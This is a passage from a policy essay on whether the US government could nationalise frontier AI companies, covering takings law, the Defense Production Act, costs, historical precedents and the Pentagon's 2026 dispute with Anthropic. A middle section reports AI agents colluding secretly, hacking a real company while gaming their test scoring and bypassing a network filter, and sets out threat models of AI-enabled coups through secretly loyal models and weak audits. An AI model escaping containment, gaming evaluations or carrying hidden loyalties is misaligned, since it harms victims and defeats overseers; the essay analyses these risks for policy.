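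Calling the levy a tax also affects its chances in Congress. The Democrats' 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Tax and spending measures can pass with a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, but its rules exclude provisions that affect the budget only incidentally. Those rules might well exclude the commission's power to vote the shares and choose directors, in which case the public would get income from the shares but no control over the companies.

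### Taking the companies and paying for them

Congress could avoid the dispute by authorising a takeover and paying the owners. The courts accept almost any public purpose as grounds for taking property. In 2005 the Supreme Court allowed a Connecticut city to take people's homes for a private development because the city hoped it would bring jobs and tax revenue. Military security or public control of a dangerous technology would easily qualify, so the owners would mostly be contesting the price.

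The owners of a nationalised AI company could fight over compensation for a long time. In 1973 Congress passed a law to reorganise the bankrupt railways of the north-east, most of which ended up in Conrail, a company the law created. The Supreme Court allowed the transfer because the owners could sue for any shortfall in payment, and the largest claims lasted until the early 1980s.

The normal standard for compensation is fair market value. That is easy to find for Anthropic's ordinary shares, which trade every day, but harder for OpenAI's, which have no public market. The special shares held by Anthropic's founders and trust, which the government would need to run the company, are even harder to value because nobody can buy them.

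The government might try to take only a copy of the models' weights. It would still owe compensation, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets are property. But the company could go on selling access to its models, so the government might owe far less than it would for the whole business.

### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The mills' managers stayed in their jobs but worked for the government. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

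Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorised the seizure, and being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to take over factories at home to stop a strike. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and later courts have relied mostly on his reasoning. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised what he does and smallest when he acts against its wishes. If Congress has been silent, his power depends more on circumstances. Truman's power was at its smallest, because five years earlier Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories in labour disputes and had decided against it.

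A president who seized an AI company without Congress would have a similar problem. The original DPA of 1950 let the government requisition property, with compensation. Truman's lawyers admitted he had not met its conditions and complained that the procedure was too slow. Congress let that power expire in 1953 and has not restored it, which a court could take as a sign that Congress does not want presidents to have it.

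The draft law of 1948 still allows the president to take possession of a plant if its owner refuses to fill certain military orders, but the government must pay fair compensation. Congress wrote the law with factories and mines in mind. Anthropic trains its models largely on other companies' computers, so it is unclear what "plant" the president would seize.

Truman held the steel mills for eight weeks and then gave them back. An AI company might not get everything back, because officials could copy its model weights on the first day. A judge could order them to delete the copies but would struggle to check that they had.

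### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The DPA is still the president's strongest tool, but its strength depends on what he demands. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein examined the possible demands in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), while the Pentagon was threatening to use the Act against the company.

The government has the strongest legal basis when it uses the Act to put its orders ahead of other customers'. Agencies do this regularly, including for software. Applied to AI, this would give them earlier access to the same model everyone else gets.

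Under the Act, the president can also make companies accept new contracts and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities". The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. It has rarely used that power since, so courts have had little chance to rule on its limits.

It is less clear whether the government could force Anthropic to drop its terms of use. The government could argue that it wants the same model under a different contract. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The regulations let a company reject an order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the allocation power's broad wording slightly favours the government.

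Forced retraining is harder to justify, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Some agencies believe they can make companies supply things they don't normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, replies that Congress would have clearly stated such a power if it had meant to grant it. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But courts are suspicious when officials find vast powers in vague wording, and the Supreme Court used this principle against Trump's emergency tariffs. Anthropic might also argue that training a model is a form of speech, a question the courts have not settled.

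When the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, one judge refused, ruling that Congress had chosen not to grant that authority, but the FBI was relying on a much weaker law than the DPA. A company that received a DPA order would probably obey under protest, since refusal can be a crime, and ask a court to suspend the order within days. Many companies would give in before an order was issued because, as Baker notes, the possibility of one is sometimes enough.

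The Act appears to be in force, but only under a short extension. When Rozenshtein wrote, it was due to expire in September 2026. Trump signed a stopgap budget law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities the law extends. The law's funding runs out on 11 December, and the DPA extension probably does too. Congress used to renew the Act for five or six years at a time, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* explains. Another short extension is possible this time, and The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) mentions January or March 2027 as possible new budget deadlines.

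The September law doesn't seem to have changed the president's powers. The heading of the relevant section in the Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft describes it only as an extension. An amendment that House members submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would stop the president from controlling the general civilian distribution of any material for more than a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. This would weaken Hastings-Woodhouse's route to a centralised project, because private developers cut off from computing power could wait for the controls to end, though a wait of up to 18 months is a long time in AI.

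None of this supports Ackerman's idea of using the DPA to confiscate the companies. The Act lets the president direct what a company produces and who receives it, but not take its shares. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), a Cato Institute essay, accuses presidents of both parties of stretching the law, but even it complains about subsidies for favoured industries. The Act's old requisition power required the government to pay for what it took, and any new one would too, because Congress cannot repeal the takings clause with an ordinary law.

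The government can confiscate property without payment as punishment for a crime, which is roughly what France did to Renault. But it would have to convict the companies in court first, because the Constitution forbids Congress from declaring anyone guilty by statute. The other lawful way to pay the owners nothing is to wait until their shares are worthless, so a crash would get Ackerman closer to his goal than the Defense Production Act would.

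### The price of half, and of everything

Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The latest figure for OpenAI is $1.25 trillion, from November's funding round, which its finance chief confirmed in a television interview reported in Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars* (2026). That valuation excludes the money raised in the round, which had reached $15 billion by the time of Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, too little to matter here.

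The federal government spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. The percentages in the table compare each purchase with that sum.

| | Half | Whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at its listing price | $750 billion (11%) | $1.5 trillion (21%) |
| OpenAI at its November valuation | $625 billion (9%) | $1.25 trillion (18%) |
| Both | $1.375 trillion (20%) | $2.75 trillion (39%) |

Buying half of both companies would cost more than the $1.15 trillion that the House voted to authorise for defence in fiscal 2027 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). Unlike defence spending, the purchase would give the government valuable shares, but it would have to borrow nearly all of the money. At 4%, the interest would be $55 billion a year, and the shares might pay no dividend.

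These prices are for existing shares. If the government bought newly issued ones instead, half of Anthropic would cost $1.5 trillion. The company would then be worth $3 trillion, half of it the existing business and half the government's cash. Buying new shares makes sense only if the company needs an enormous amount of money.

The cost of a takeover would depend heavily on its date. Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading just above $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell to $73.85 on 25 November and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December (CNA, *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*). At that record, the whole company was worth almost $2.2 trillion (ABC Bourse, 2026, *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%*). CNA's figure is $1.63 trillion, probably because it leaves out options and restricted shares, which a buyer of the whole company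 would also have to pay for. On the higher figure, the price of half the company rose by more than $400 billion in eight days.

Waiting has also made a takeover more expensive. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February, when the Pentagon threatened it (Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026)). By May, investors valued it at $965 billion (Mint's *OpenAI cuts valuation target by $150 bn to $1.25 tn*). A half stake would have cost $190 billion in February, about a quarter of its price at the listing.

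The buyer would also have to cover the companies' losses. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, not counting $2.6 billion of pay in shares. That was up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. The combined loss for those two quarters exceeds the $14 billion that its internal documents reportedly projected for the whole year, though the measures may differ. If losses continued at that rate, a government that owned all of OpenAI would need over $40 billion a year from Congress or lenders.

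### How a threat changes the price

Investors would react long before the government took anything. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that Congress will pass the Sanders tax and the courts will uphold it, and that the tax would halve the value of each Anthropic share. A share worth $83 without the threat would be worth about $70.50 (70% of $83 plus 30% of $41.50), and Anthropic would lose about $225 billion in value. If investors saw the same 30% chance of complete confiscation without payment, the price would fall to about $58.

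A threat to buy could instead push the price up, because buyers usually pay more than the market price to get control of a listed company. If investors saw a 30% chance that the government would pay 30% extra, the share would rise to about $90.50. A politician who talks vaguely about nationalisation could therefore move the price either way, depending on whether investors expect to be paid.

Threatening a company might not lower the price the government pays to take it, because courts generally try to value property as if the government's plan had never affected it. The owners would therefore ask for the price from before the threat. They have no such protection in a negotiated deal, and may accept much less if they fear confiscation.

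The lower share price would also hurt a company that needed to raise money. At $70.50, Anthropic would have to sell about 18% more shares to raise the same amount as at $83. OpenAI, which has larger losses and no public listing, might find no investors willing to buy. A serious threat of nationalisation could even bankrupt the company and let the government buy it cheaply, after years of lost work.

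### What is left if the staff leave

A purchase would give the government the weights, code, data, customers and computing contracts, but not the people. Employees can resign, and California, where both companies are based, doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him.

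The existing models would keep working for a while, but Schneier and Sanders estimate that a frontier model loses its value within months. Much of the $1.5 trillion price must therefore be for models that Anthropic has not built yet. If half of the price depends on its researchers building those models, and they leave, the government will have paid $750 billion for models it doesn't get.

Paying more for the shares doesn't solve the problem of employees leaving. Confiscation would wipe out their savings and give them a strong reason to leave, but a full purchase would make many of them rich enough to stop working. The seven founders' shares alone were worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price. Private buyers deal with this by paying part of the price later, to people who stay. The government could do the same, but Congress would have to approve large bonuses for people who had just become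 multimillionaires at public expense.

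## Whether a government could run frontier AI development well and without abuse

A government that bought an AI company and persuaded the staff to stay might still run it badly, or run it well and use the models against its opponents. American history offers good evidence about competence but less about abuse. The most serious argument about abuse is that AI could let a government rule without the cooperation of large numbers of people, which no past ruler could do.

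Civil servants did little of the technical work in any of the main precedents.

| Precedent | Owner | Who ran it day to day | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways under federal control, 1917–1920 | Private shareholders | Railway staff, under a federal director general | The armed forces, businesses and passengers |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | The government | The army, with companies and universities under contract | The armed forces |
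| Atomic Energy Commission's monopoly, 1947–1954 | The government | Companies and universities under contract to a civilian commission | Mostly the armed forces |
| National laboratories, 1940s to today | The government | Contractors, at 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories | Government and researchers |

### Pooling the railways

When America entered the First World War in April 1917, many of its railway companies were bankrupt and operating costs were rising, according to *The Railway Control Act* (Groff, 2021). Five railway executives formed a board to coordinate the lines voluntarily, but *The Railroads under Government Operation* (Cunningham, 1921) judged the results unsatisfactory. On 26 December President Wilson took control of the whole system and put his treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge. More than two million workers came under federal direction, according to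 *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*.

The shareholders kept their shares. The state took control of the companies and in effect paid rent, promising them a sum each year equal to their average annual net operating income for the three years to June 1917. Financial History (2024) puts the total payment at just over $1 billion, but that is probably the Treasury's net loss, since the guarantee alone came to roughly $900 million a year.

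McAdoo made the railway companies share terminals and freight cars, which antitrust law had made difficult, and his administration ordered locomotives to standard designs. Martorelli (2024) calls the experiment "reasonably successful" but controversial, and points out that the government did not repeat it in the Second World War. Rockoff (2004), in *Until it's Over, Over There*, finds America's overall mobilisation remarkable despite the criticism it attracted, though his assessment covers far more than railways.

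Political reluctance to raise prices made the losses worse. The administration raised freight rates by about a quarter in 1918 but held them there through 1919, while wages and other costs kept rising. The regulator allowed another large increase within months of the railways' return to private management in March 1920. A government running ChatGPT might find it just as hard to raise the subscription price before an election.

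Pooling would work for AI companies too, since the government could combine their chips and stop them from duplicating training runs. But railways were an old technology in 1917, and McAdoo only had to use them to move more freight. His customers also had few alternatives, whereas a business that disliked a state-run model could switch to a Chinese one the same day.

The finances of AI are almost the reverse of the railways'. After the war, McAdoo asked Congress for five more years of control because he doubted that private owners would make the huge investments the railways needed, according to Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*. Investors are eager to fund the leading AI companies, so a takeover would require the government to replace private capital that now costs it nothing.

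### The bomb and the commission that inherited it

The Manhattan Project is the best evidence that a state can develop a new technology quickly. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and the first atomic bomb exploded in New Mexico 34 months later. The project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, which is less than half of what Anthropic raised in its listing.

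The army commanded the Manhattan Project, but the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, and the chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors for a fee of one dollar. Groves also funded several ways of making bomb fuel at once, and when one design for a plutonium bomb failed in 1944, Los Alamos reorganised around another. A single project can run competing experiments, provided its leader will fund approaches that may fail. This partly answers Thierer's objection that the government would have to guess which approach will work.

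Groves had advantages at the Manhattan Project that an AI project would lack. He had one customer and didn't have to sell anything, he had no private bomb industry to absorb, and everyone could tell when the job was finished. His scientists accepted secrecy and modest pay because they feared a German bomb, and many of the best returned to their universities within months of Japan's surrender. AI researchers could leave at any time for a foreign laboratory or a new company. Despite the secrecy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb.

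In 1947 the Manhattan Project passed to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members answered to the president and a powerful congressional committee. The law gave the commission a monopoly on nuclear fuel and the plants that made it. The commission served the military very well. America had about a dozen bombs in 1947 and well over a thousand by 1954, and the commission's contractors tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952.

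Civilian users got much less. No American power station ran on nuclear energy during the monopoly, and in 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under licence, partly to speed up development. The monopoly may not have been the main cause of the delay, because the technology was immature and weapons programmes had first claim on uranium and engineers. But officials running an AI monopoly could easily set the same priorities. With chips scarce, they would have to choose between the intelligence agencies, which would have better access to them, and the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots.

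### Laboratories under contract

The national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project and kept its structure. The government owns the buildings and sets the goals, while a university, company or nonprofit employs the staff. This lets the laboratories pay more than the civil service and gives researchers some distance from politicians. The same structure would suit a public AI laboratory better than that of an ordinary agency.

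The Energy Department's national laboratories have done excellent science, often late and over budget. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California, opened in 2009 at a cost of about $3.5 billion, roughly three times the early estimate. In December 2022 it produced a fusion reaction that released more energy than the laser had delivered to the fuel, about ten years after the original target date. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has rated the department's contract management high-risk since 1990.

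Fusion researchers could work patiently for ten years because no company was about to succeed first, but a frontier AI laboratory that moved so slowly would be unable to compete. The US Department of Energy announced the contract for El Capitan, its most powerful supercomputer, in August 2019, and the machine was not fully running until late 2024. If Schneier and Sanders are right that a frontier model loses its value within months, a laboratory that bought computers at that pace would train each model on equipment that private companies had already replaced.

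### The government's present staff, pay and computers

Civil service pay for most specialists is capped at just under $200,000 a year. Contractors can pay more, but the government generally reimburses them for no more than about $670,000 of an employee's annual pay, with exceptions for scarce specialists. In 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. A sense of public duty attracts some people to government work, but it would have to make up for a very large difference in pay.

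The government has few people who could build a frontier model. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced a Tech Force of about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, who would serve for about two years. The Commerce Department office that tests frontier models is small. Congress gave it at most $10 million for 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute.

El Capitan has more than 44,000 processors and draws about 30 megawatts, while OpenAI's planned site in Georgia would draw about a hundred times as much. The Energy Department has announced a far larger machine, Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, but it is relying on Oracle and Nvidia to build it. xAI had a cluster of 100,000 older-generation chips in 2024.

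These shortages are a serious obstacle to a public laboratory that starts from nothing. They matter less for a takeover, which would bring computers and at least some staff. But whoever owns the company, the government would still need its own experts to judge whether the laboratory's managers were telling the truth about a dangerous model.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The private companies' record in 2026 is a poor standard to hold a government to. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into computer systems when, between 11 and 13 July, the agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed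 mainly to be trying to work out how the test scored them.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Just over three weeks later, an agent in training bypassed a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use that involved tools for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

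OpenAI gave up a product release during an intense race, so commercial pressure did not always determine what it did. Private ownership may still be partly to blame, since a company racing its rivals has a reason to skimp on containment, and OpenAI itself decided when to pause and when to resume.

Anthropic's experience also makes ownership a less convincing explanation for such failures. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, while founders and a trust hold most of the control of Anthropic, yet both companies failed in much the same way. Both are in the AI race, and both have few reliable methods for containing agents that are good at hacking.

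A state project would face the same technical problem as private companies, and might face a worse version because its military customers would want models that are good at breaking into networks. It would still be racing China, and Forethought notes that teams inside a single project can race one another too. Its main advantage would be the national laboratories' experience with sealed networks, which they already use for classified work. A law could also require private companies to run dangerous tests on such networks.

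The Atomic Energy Commission had a comparable accident on 1 March 1954, when a hydrogen bomb it tested at Bikini Atoll exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told reporters that the boat must have been well inside the danger zone, although it had been outside.

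Hugging Face was free to announce that it had been attacked, and outside investigators published their findings within six weeks. If a similar incident had happened in a state project, officials could have classified it, and the victim might never have learned who was responsible. The events of 2026 therefore strongly support compulsory containment standards and independent inspectors, but only weakly support nationalisation.

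### Power without cooperation

The argument about abuse starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to carry out a coup and officials to run the country afterwards. When President Yoon of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, several commanders refused his orders, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. In 1972, Richard Nixon's staff gave the head of the American tax service a list of hundreds of political opponents to investigate, and he locked it in a safe instead.

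Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how AI could remove this restraint. It assumes AI far beyond today's, better than top human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and eventually able to control robots that replace soldiers. Someone could then use it to seize power in three ways:

- **Open loyalty.** A president insists that the AI systems replacing officials and soldiers obey him. He has a plausible legal claim to their obedience, and in a crisis nobody takes time to settle what they should do if he breaks the law.
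- **Secret loyalty.** A developer trains models that appear to serve everyone but really serve one person. Those models help to build the next generation and pass the loyalty on, until it reaches systems that the army uses.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan a takeover, hack the army's machines or build weapons in secret.

A coup wouldn't require a fully automated army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions, because the plotters kept everyone else from intervening.

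A president could also abuse AI without a coup, and much sooner. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. The US Internal Revenue Service, for example, audits fewer than one individual return in a hundred. With cheap AI, it could examine every return that a president's critics had ever filed, without needing many inspectors willing to do it. Each audit might be legal, but it would be an abuse to choose people because they had criticised the president.

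A good objection is that AI could check a leader better than people do. Many soldiers obey illegal orders out of fear or habit. A model trained to follow the law could refuse every time, and nobody could coerce it by threatening its family. Forethought itself wants governments to require such models. Whether AI restrains a leader or frees him from restraint therefore depends largely on who decides how it is trained, and in a state monopoly that person may work for the leader.

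Today's systems may already reduce the number of accomplices that some plots need, though they are not close to replacing an army. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos lets a smaller group cause targeted disruption. Replacing a government is much harder than disrupting it, because a group that shut down the army's communications would still need people to obey its orders.

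### Company heads and project directors

The same argument applies to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei or Elon Musk. Frontier companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, and a chief executive could demand a version without the usual restrictions, saying it made him more productive. Once AI does most of the research, he could also replace the employees who might have reported him. Forethought considers company executives the most likely source of secret loyalties.

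An AI company's chief executive starts with less power than a president. He has no army, tax inspectors or legal right to give orders to the public, and the government can arrest him if it discovers he is planning to seize power. He would have to act secretly or build up enormous economic power first, whereas a president could begin with orders that look lawful. But voters can remove a president. The public has no vote at Anthropic, where the founders hold a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters.

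Nationalisation would transfer control of frontier AI from chief executives to whoever ran the state's laboratory. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the government merges all frontier development into a single project and appoints a scientist to lead it. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, secretly makes the next models loyal to him, and eventually uses the army's robots to surround the White House. Public ownership makes this easier, because no rival laboratory has the expertise to inspect his models.

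While several private companies compete, the commander of the army and the developers of the best AI are different people with different interests. A single state project would put both the army and AI development under the president. Forethought adds that a president has limited time, so he could supervise one project much more closely than five. Closer supervision would help if the danger came from the project's director, but it would make things worse if the danger came from the president.

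Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI began to improve very rapidly, the first project to build AGI could decide for itself whether to share power. This scenario is speculative and depends heavily on the speed of progress, but in it a government could lose control of a project it owned, just as private shareholders could.

### Safeguards, and who could remove them

Forethought proposes most of the safeguards in the table. It acknowledges several of the weaknesses, and others follow from how American government works.

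| Safeguard | Purpose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train models to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup | Deny a plotter the help of ordinary AI systems | Whoever controls training can make a copy that doesn't refuse |
| Require several officers to approve orders to automated forces | Keep any one person from commanding enough force | A president can dismiss officers who object |
| Audit models, training data and code for hidden loyalties | Expose a model that secretly serves one person | The auditors may have weaker AI than the laboratory they inspect |
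| Store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places | Reveal later tampering | It can't reveal a loyalty that training put there |
| Log how everyone uses the models, including senior leaders | Let outsiders spot suspicious requests | Secrecy rules may keep the logs from Congress |
| Buy military AI from several independent developers | Limit the damage from one compromised supplier | A single national project rules it out |
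| Share the best planning tools with legislators and other parties | Give opponents advice as good as the leader's | Wider access makes theft and misuse easier |

Model refusals are the easiest safeguard to test now, and the results are poor. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 American and Chinese models for help with gaining power at someone else's expense. The requests named no method, so the method could not have been the reason for a refusal. On average, the models refused 23.6% of the requests. They refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society, so most requests got some help even at that scale.

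These figures don't show that most models would assist a coup. The requests covered workplaces, markets and fiction as well as government, and taking power from someone is often legitimate, as when an opposition party wins an election. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed some answers. But refusal rates for requests that shifted power ranged from 1.0% to 35.1% across models, so a plotter who could choose among them would pick a compliant one. The head of a state monopoly wouldn't have that choice, but could have engineers remove the refusals.

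Other safeguards depend on people outside the project. Forethought wants the law to treat logs of government AI use as official records, to let whistleblowers from secret programmes speak to Congress, and to give the GAO more capacity to audit national security systems. AI should be easier to audit than people, because it leaves a written record that another AI can search. Democrats will have the power and a strong motive to demand such records when they take over Congress in January.

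A centralised project would need stricter limits. Forethought suggests banning it from buying advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a special division to prepare for an attempt by insiders to seize power, and would separate the staff who measure risks from those who manage them. Barnett and Scher say one advantage of a national project is that it could impose safeguards centrally, but they also list authoritarian power grabs among the failures it would have to avoid.

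The weakness of almost all of these rules is that the person they restrain may be able to repeal them. Forethought replies that a president can't alter a supplier's contract alone, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared. Both points are reasonable, but the contract no longer offers this protection if the state owns the supplier. Forethought also argues that leaders who don't know who will be in a position to seize power should all want protection against a takeover, but this is unlikely to persuade a president who already controls the only frontier laboratory.

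Some safeguards against coups could also make AI harder to control. In an Alignment Forum discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups*, one participant expects audits to reduce the risk of both coups and AI takeover, but thinks other measures could make AI takeover more likely. For example, a model that judges whether its orders are lawful will sometimes disobey. People who fear AI takeover more than they fear politicians seizing power may prefer a model that always follows orders.

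AI researchers are a check on abuse while companies still need them. Manhattan Project scientists founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945 and supported the law that put atomic energy under civilian control. Forethought proposes a similar coalition of AI researchers, who could refuse to work on certain uses. Their influence will shrink as AI takes over their work, so any rules they want should become law soon.

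Forethought also recommends drafting the rules for a government project in advance, since officials will probably create the project in a crisis and use whatever plan is available. Its proposed rules include outside audits, a governing board that represents several interests, and an expiry date. The return of the railways suggests that an expiry date can work. The 1918 law required the government to give them back within 21 months of the end of the war, and Congress kept to that deadline even though McAdoo asked for five more years.

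### What the precedents leave open

A government can run a large technical project if it hires capable organisations, pays for more than one approach and knows what it wants. A secret military AI laboratory with its own data centres would be fairly similar to the Manhattan Project. But the American government has never run a business that serves hundreds of millions of customers and replaces its main product every few months.

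The precedents also don't show whether private owners would have done better. There was no commercial bomb programme to compare with Groves's, and Wilson took over the railways only after the companies had tried to coordinate themselves, with disappointing results. War made people tolerate costs, secrecy and orders that they might have resisted in peacetime. If Washington took over the AI companies while they were growing quickly and attracting capital, it would be doing something none of these governments tried.

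Secrecy can protect a state monopoly from scrutiny for decades, as it did in the US nuclear programme. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then the Atomic Energy Commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was. In April 1947 an officer at the commission ordered staff to withhold documents about human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The public did not learn any of the patients' names until 1993, when a newspaper investigation identified a few of them.

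But the precedents provide little evidence about the risk of a coup, because every one of these projects needed many people's willing cooperation. McAdoo depended on two million railway workers and on votes in Congress, so he had no way to keep the railways when Congress refused him more time. The director of a largely automated AI laboratory might not need the workers, and we can't tell from history whether he would still accept a vote to end his control.

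## Whether public ownership would make military use of AI accountable

If the state owned the AI companies, the government could decide what its armed forces do with AI without having to ask a supplier. Accountability also requires that the public can find out what the armed forces have done, and that somebody answers for wrongful harm. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is the best evidence available, because the court case put private emails and official memos on the public record.

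### The contract and its two red lines

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Military users had a looser usage policy than ordinary customers and could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence or attack computer networks. But the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (in which weapons attack without a human decision), which are Anthropic's red lines.

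Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its red lines. The Pentagon or a contractor runs the model on systems that Anthropic can't enter. The company can't read what users type, alter the model or switch it off. The government version scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores. If an officer had crossed a red line, the company might well have learned of it through press reports.

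In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its red lines. On 9 January 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Dario Amodei explained his refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

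Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* quotes a defence official who said before the meeting that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now". Hegseth praised Claude, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers defence systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide an unrestricted service. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

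Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3.47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, although the Pentagon would go on using Claude for up to six months. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and said the two sides were "very close".

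### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced that it would supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Sam Altman said the agreement limited the same two uses, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic had tried for months without success to get those limits, so it was natural to ask how OpenAI had got them in an evening.

The excerpts OpenAI published suggest it had accepted weaker limits. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", and the restrictions largely repeat existing rules. For instance, the weapons clause bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

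The main policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve every attack. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. Because the directive is only a policy, the department can change it without asking Congress.

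OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. Critics doubted that the published wording did this. After several days of criticism, Altman said the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the two sides added a ban on intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. OpenAI also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

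OpenAI planned to run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and security-cleared staff. That could give it a better chance of noticing misuse than Anthropic had. Amodei called this "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his employees. He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, and outsiders can't judge his claim without the full contract.

### Two laws and two courts

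Hegseth had based the designation on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

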